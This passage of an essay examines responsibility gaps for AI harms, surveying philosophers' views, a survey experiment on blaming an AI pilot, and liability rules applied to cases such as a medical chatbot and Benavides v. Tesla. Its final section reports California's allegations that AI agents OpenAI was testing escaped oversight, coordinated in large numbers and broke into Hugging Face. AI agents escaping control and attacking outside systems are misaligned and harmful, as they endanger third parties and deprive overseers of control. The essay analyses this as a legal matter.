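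Kiener's best reply is to ask what blame would add once everyone has answered. He still allows blame if the answers show that someone was at fault. If they don't, the accident begins to resemble a storm, for which nobody expects to find a culprit. The comparison is imperfect because people chose to build the machine and may have profited from it, which is a good reason to make them pay but a weaker reason to condemn them.

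### Can a machine be held responsible?

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, considers whether we could hold the machine itself responsible, which most philosophers rule out. He starts with the ways people hold one another responsible and asks which of them could work on a machine, rather than first arguing that machines are moral agents.

Resentment plainly has no effect on some machines, such as a lift. But people also use sanctions to correct behaviour, and a system that learns can change in response to correction. Tigard observes that the law fines companies even though a company is unlikely to respond with the right feelings. If those fines are still worthwhile, a machine's inability to feel guilt does not make every sanction on it pointless. He admits that machines would be responsible in a more limited sense than people are, and that sanctions are less likely to work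 on an AI that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

The comparison with companies is of limited help. A fine works because a company has owners who lose money and managers who can decide to act differently. As far as anyone knows, an AI loses nothing by being retrained, and the developer does the retraining. If the public came to regard retraining as holding the AI responsible, the developer would have a convenient way to avoid a penalty.

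Lauwaert and Oimann think it absurd to hold today's machines responsible, because responsibility only makes sense for something that others' reactions can affect. They don't rule it out for future machines. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, they ask, would it still be nonsense to say that a robot might one day feel pain? In *Moral AI*, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer think that moral sanctions may apply to AI to some extent, so they seem closer to Tigard.

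### Deserved blame and useful sanctions

These disputes reflect an older one about why people blame and punish at all. Some hold that a penalty is proper because the person deserves it for what they did, and others that it is proper because of what it achieves, such as making companies more careful. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, likewise trace much of the debate about AI to old disagreements over the importance of reactions such as resentment.

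The table compares the philosophers' positions with *Moral AI*. The comparison is an interpretation, since the philosophers do not discuss the book, and the last row is based only on the book's definition of responsibility.

| View | Is foreseeing a general risk enough? | What makes a response proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No; a person needs control over the machine's behaviour | It has to be just, which requires control |
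| Sparrow | No, if the machine acted on its own ends | Mainly desert, though he also wants prosecutions to restrain war |
| Lauwaert and Oimann | Yes, for someone who chose to take the risk | Prevention and respect for the victim |
| Kiener | Foresight is not needed for owing an answer | The victim's claim to an answer; blame only for fault |
| Tigard | Not the main issue, since the target is the machine | Largely what the response achieves |
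| *Moral AI* | Left open | Left open |

The last answer in the table has practical consequences. If Matthias's lift injures someone in a way its maker could not have foreseen, the law could still make the maker pay. That would close the legal gap, since the victim would get compensation and the maker would have a reason to look for the next fault. But the moral gap would remain, because the maker did nothing wrong, and anyone who thinks blame must be deserved would still find nobody to blame.

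Someone who cares only about results could reply that nothing is missing, because the payment has done everything a sanction is for. But on that view, if jailing a blameless engineer frightened every other engineer into testing more carefully, the blameless engineer would be properly subject to prison and therefore responsible, which few people would accept. It is more plausible to read "properly subject to sanctions" as meaning that a company may have to pay because payment is useful, while blame and prison have to be deserved.

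On that reading, the law could address two of the book's concerns, careless companies and uncompensated victims, without establishing that anyone deserves blame. Matthias also seems to have moved towards practical remedies. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Whom people blame for a robot's war crime

The remaining moral gap could still cause trouble if people insist on finding a culprit, as the philosopher John Danaher has argued they will. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2020) summarises his argument that humans are natural retributivists, who want to punish a wrongdoer whenever they see harm. He expects more robots to mean more harm for which neither the robot nor its maker is a suitable target for punishment. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, and they may punish the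 wrong person.

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an online experiment. They recruited 398 people and removed those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers, leaving 307 (103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Everyone read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Each participant was randomly assigned a version in which the pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were each responsible, causally and morally, on scales from 1 to 7.

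Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, with medium to large differences of 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Even so, the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany and close to it in Japan. On the whole, these participants were more willing to hold a machine morally responsible than Sparrow had expected people to be.

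Participants in all three countries held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse humans who work with an autonomous system, but the general who sent the AI was rated less responsible only in comparison with Woods, who had dropped the bomb himself in the other version. The AI version had no human pilot to blame, and participants shifted some of that blame to the general, but not all of it. Averaged over pilot and general, responsibility did not differ significantly between the two versions. However, the experiment had only about 45 to 60 people per version in each country, so it could have missed a modest difference.

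This study tested one story on online workers in three rich democracies, and earlier findings are mixed. Kneer and Christen cite one study in which people judged AI much less harshly than humans for breaking moral norms, and another in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine. It is also unclear why participants blamed EMEX2. They may have believed it was malicious, or they may have talked as if it had intentions without believing it did.

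Even so, the result gives some support to the book's third fear, that people will shift responsibility onto the AI. Participants assigned a good deal of responsibility to a machine even though they could have blamed a general in the story. If a company says its algorithm made a decision, the public may be partly willing to agree.

The experiment cannot show who *ought* to be blamed, because a majority can blame the wrong party. Kneer and Christen expect philosophers who deny the gap to welcome the finding that people blame the general, but they treat people's blame of the machine as a mistake. Both findings come from the same people answering the same kind of question, so anyone who accepts one as moral insight and dismisses the other as an error needs a separate argument, such as one based on the general's knowledge of the risk or the machine's inability to suffer. The strength of that argument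 would not depend on the survey's results.

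## How responsibility could be shared among developers, deployers and users

Uber designed the driving system, ran the tests and employed the safety driver, so most questions about the Tempe crash concerned one company. Conitzer and his co-authors also give a harder example, in which a start-up builds a medical chatbot on one of OpenAI's GPT models, the chatbot gives harmful advice, and someone dies. The question is then whether the start-up or OpenAI is responsible.

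OpenAI is the developer here because it built the underlying model. The start-up that offers the system to the public is the deployer, and the person who asks for advice is the user. Suppose the user describes chest pain, the chatbot tells him it is indigestion, and he dies of a heart attack that night.

| Party | What it could control | What it could know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (developer) | How it trained and tested the model; who may buy access, and for what | That the model sometimes gives confident but wrong medical answers |
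| Start-up (deployer) | Whether to offer medical advice at all; the chatbot's instructions, warnings and tests | Who its users are and what they ask; little about how OpenAI trained the model |
| User | Whether to rely on the answer or see a doctor | His own symptoms; little about how often the chatbot is wrong |

The start-up usually looks most responsible because it chose to sell medical advice. The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) likewise places the burden on the businesses that deploy AI, particularly as US federal regulation weakens. But the case against OpenAI is stronger if it changed the model after the start-up had tested it, or knew of a dangerous fault and didn't disclose it. A contract forbidding medical use would be a poor excuse for OpenAI if it could see that nearly all the start-up's traffic was medical questions and kept collecting fees.

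The user is the least plausible party to hold responsible. People consult a medical chatbot because they can't judge their own symptoms, so it is hard to blame them for believing it.

OpenAI knows the model's weaknesses and the start-up knows the patients. Each might say that it could not have predicted this death, but that excuses little if it could have learned what it needed with one email to the other. If both could have asked and neither did, this is a case of many hands rather than a responsibility gap.

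### Why unsafe products can pay

Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer fear that firms which escape responsibility will sell unsafe products, and their account of how companies work helps explain why. According to Szczęch, they say that AI developers put ethics second because they want a product that makes money soon. After the launch, staff add to the product instead of going back to fix ethical problems. There is also no agreed measure of a product's moral effects, so a manager can report sales growth every week but has no comparable figure for harm.

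Ethics Unwrapped says the authors also want to overcome the "fail fast and fail often" culture of many AI start-ups. Releasing a product early and fixing its faults later is sensible for a photo app, but a patient may be the first to discover a fault in a medical chatbot.

The start-up has more financial reason to test the chatbot if it expects to pay for the harm the chatbot causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing the chatbot with doctors costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a death in its first year from 2% to 1%. If a death would cost the start-up $10 million in damages, the test saves it $100,000 on average and is worth buying. If the start-up expects to pay no damages, the test saves it nothing.

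The start-up may skip the test even if the law is clear. If it has only $1 million, it can lose no more than that, and the test saves it just $10,000 on average. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer's worry therefore applies to small companies that know they are responsible but could never pay for the harm. Compulsory insurance would help, provided insurers charged careless companies more.

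Reputation also restrains companies, since few people would use a chatbot known to have killed someone. But patients can't easily compare error rates before they choose, and a start-up that needs to impress investors this year may not care much about its reputation in five years. Very heavy liability, however, could keep a useful chatbot from people who have no doctor. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer would also count that as a loss, because they think it might be immoral to halt AI that has already proved beneficial.

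### The five calls to action

Szczęch lists five calls to action from the book's last chapter. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer want companies to use technical tools for moral AI more widely, share what they learn about good practice, train their staff in AI ethics and talk to the people who use their products. The fifth call is for public policy on moral AI.

The first four are mainly ways to prevent harm. A tool might catch the chatbot's mistake about chest pain before launch, and talking with users might reveal that people consult it at night instead of calling an ambulance. Neither would establish who owes the family anything if the man died anyway. Only public policy can do that directly, by making someone liable.

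Shared practice and training indirectly affect responsibility, through the knowledge condition. Once companies commonly test medical chatbots with doctors, a start-up that doesn't can hardly say it had no way of knowing better. The authors want this training to reach product managers, marketers and executives as well as engineers, as Ethics Unwrapped notes. That would make it harder for the people who set the deadlines to say they didn't know.

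But the first four calls depend heavily on companies' goodwill, and Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer give reasons to doubt it in their own argument about incentives. Szczęch reports that they criticise existing tools for ignoring the time and money pressures inside companies. A start-up under that pressure will probably cut the training first. The fifth call therefore matters most, and its value depends on which rules the policy contains.

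### Negligence and the excuse that the AI did it

Under a negligence rule, the dead man's family must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. The rule is close to ordinary moral blame. It also gives companies a reason to take precautions, at least those a court could later find they had skipped.

The family may struggle to prove its case, however. AIhub explains that the usual way of finding fault assumes human agents, decisions made one after another and causes that people can trace. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, break all three assumptions. Even with a simpler chatbot, the companies hold nearly all the evidence the family would need to show which version of the model answered, what instructions the start-up had given it and whether better testing would have caught the error.

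Negligence law has worked well against attempts to shift responsibility onto the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812.

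California has since put a similar rule into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. In the chatbot case, neither OpenAI nor the start-up could use that defence.

AB 316 still lets a company argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The second defence is close to Matthias's argument about learning machines, so the statute removes the crudest excuse but leaves the philosophically interesting one. The two companies can also keep blaming each other.

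### Strict liability in the EU

Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date. A chatbot already on sale stays under rules from 1985, which do not mention software, unless a company later modifies the chatbot substantially.

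The family would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, which broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the death. But a court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. This helps victims considerably and gives companies a reason to look for faults that nobody has noticed yet.

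The directive also works for products with several makers. The start-up would be the manufacturer of the chatbot, and OpenAI the manufacturer of a component. If the model itself was defective, the family could claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies could settle afterwards who bears the cost. OpenAI would not be liable if the defect lay in the start-up's design or instructions.

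A court assessing a product's safety must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, so the maker of Matthias's lift could not defend itself just by saying that the lift had changed its own settings. But a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence. Where it applies, the victim of an unforeseeable fault could go uncompensated, and this is the case in which philosophers see a responsibility gap.

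The directive may also be hard to apply to a chatbot that gives advice, because its preamble excludes information from what counts as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held, under the old directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

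OpenAI or the start-up could compare the chatbot's answer to the horseradish column. The comparison is weak, because a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, while a medical chatbot is meant to produce the advice and malfunctions when that advice is badly wrong. A court might still accept the comparison, and the family's claim would depend on whether it did.

### Comparative fault and *Benavides v. Tesla*

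Comparative fault divides damages after a claim succeeds, so it can be combined with either of the other two rules. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how this works when a driver and a carmaker both contributed to a death.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly injured. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

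In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million.

| Part of the award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's share | 67% of $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | Not divided | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

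Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share, because Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own percentage. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

As in Tempe, a driver was distracted by a phone and a company's system let the distraction become deadly. The Florida jury could blame the driver twice as much as the company and still make the company pay. But punitive damages account for over four-fifths of Tesla's total. Damages based only on Tesla's share of the blame would have given it a much weaker reason to change its product.

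Dividing fault this way can leave a victim with less than they are owed when one party cannot pay its full share. Suppose a jury in the chatbot case sets damages at $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the start-up, 30% to OpenAI and 10% to the user. The family should receive $9 million from the two companies. If the start-up has only $1 million and each company pays only its own share, the family gets $4 million. If the law also makes each company liable for the other's share, OpenAI pays $8 million and the family gets the full $9 million.

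The second rule is better for victims, and it would make OpenAI more careful about whom it sells to. But it would make OpenAI pay for the start-up's carelessness, and OpenAI might respond by refusing to sell to small customers.

Comparative fault discourages people from blaming the AI. An AI cannot be a party to a lawsuit, so the jury has to divide the fault among people and organisations. Unfortunately, this gives each company a strong reason to find a person who can be assigned a larger share.

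### The human who signs off

Suppose the start-up hires a doctor to approve every answer before a patient sees it. This would be a safeguard if the doctor had enough time, but with 300 answers arriving every hour, the doctor has only 12 seconds for each. If a patient dies because of the advice, the start-up can still produce a record that a qualified human approved it.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and the technological system keeps its reputation. The safety driver in Tempe, who received the only criminal sentence, is an obvious candidate for this description.

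Ordinary users can also end up taking the blame. Tech Policy Press warns in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that when someone misuses an AI tool, blame is likely to fall on the user's ethics rather than on the system's capabilities and poor guardrails. A company similarly shifts blame to patients if its terms of service tell them to check everything with a doctor while its advertising presents the chatbot as a way to avoid seeing one.

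The natural reply is that duties should follow real control. People who approve an AI's answers have real control if they have the time and information to judge each answer and can reject it without being punished for slowing the work. A hospital doctor who spends ten minutes on each scan and ignores an obvious tumour can fairly be given much of the blame. If the doctor has only 12 seconds per scan, that would be unfair, and most of the duty stays with whoever set the pace.

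Some people who work under bad conditions still share the blame. The safety driver in Tempe still controlled where she looked, and a doctor who knowingly signs answers without reading them has done something wrong, even if the employer has done something worse. Kiener would expect both of them to answer to the family.

The reply also needs an amendment, because a company could otherwise escape its duties by giving up control. A developer might sell a model with no way to monitor or withdraw it, then truthfully say that it could do nothing once the trouble began. The law should also count the control that a company could reasonably have kept. The amended principle covers earlier decisions, such as how many answers to send the doctor and whether to sell the chatbot at all.

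### California's suit against OpenAI

In one recent case, responsibility did not have to be divided among developer, deployer and user, because OpenAI was all three. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and similar incidents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and in the preceding weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control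 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. Florida made a similar allegation in a June suit over ChatGPT, PBS News reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. These claims will support Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer's argument about incentives if courts find them true, but for now they are accusations by parties trying to win their cases.

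OpenAI has publicly replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company also cites the technical and independent reports it has published and stronger safeguards since July. At the start of December the suit was less than three weeks old, and no ruling on the allegations had been reported.

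The reply about other labs is weaker than it sounds. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried proper radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. If every lab knew that its agents might escape, an escape was also easier to foresee.

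A better argument for OpenAI would be that nobody could have predicted cooperation on the scale its agents showed. According to the California Attorney General, hundreds of them coordinated their actions in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. But the San Francisco broadcaster KQED notes that the models were told to hack, though not to break into another company. An attack on an outside system is the first kind of accident a company should plan for when it tests hacking skills.

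OpenAI also controlled the test conditions. The state objects that the company omits or removes protections from its experimental models. Doing so can be reasonable, because nobody can measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. Uber also had a reason for switching off Volvo's automatic braking. But in both cases, removing one protection made the remaining ones more important, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. The case for holding OpenAI responsible is therefore strong even without the disputed claims about its culture.

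Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that Bonta has rejected the idea of passing the blame to machines. AB 316 reflects the same view, but it concerns harm to the plaintiff, and lawyers could dispute whether that fits a suit by the state on the public's behalf. Even if the law applies, it would not stop OpenAI from arguing that the attack was unforeseeable.

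California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which under state law includes unlawful and deceptive business practices, and of being a public nuisance. It is not relying on negligence or strict product liability. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Boone reports that the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

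The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. Eighty losses of control at $2,500 each come to $200,000 per defendant, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions about testing. If the court instead counted a violation for each of a million people misled about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.
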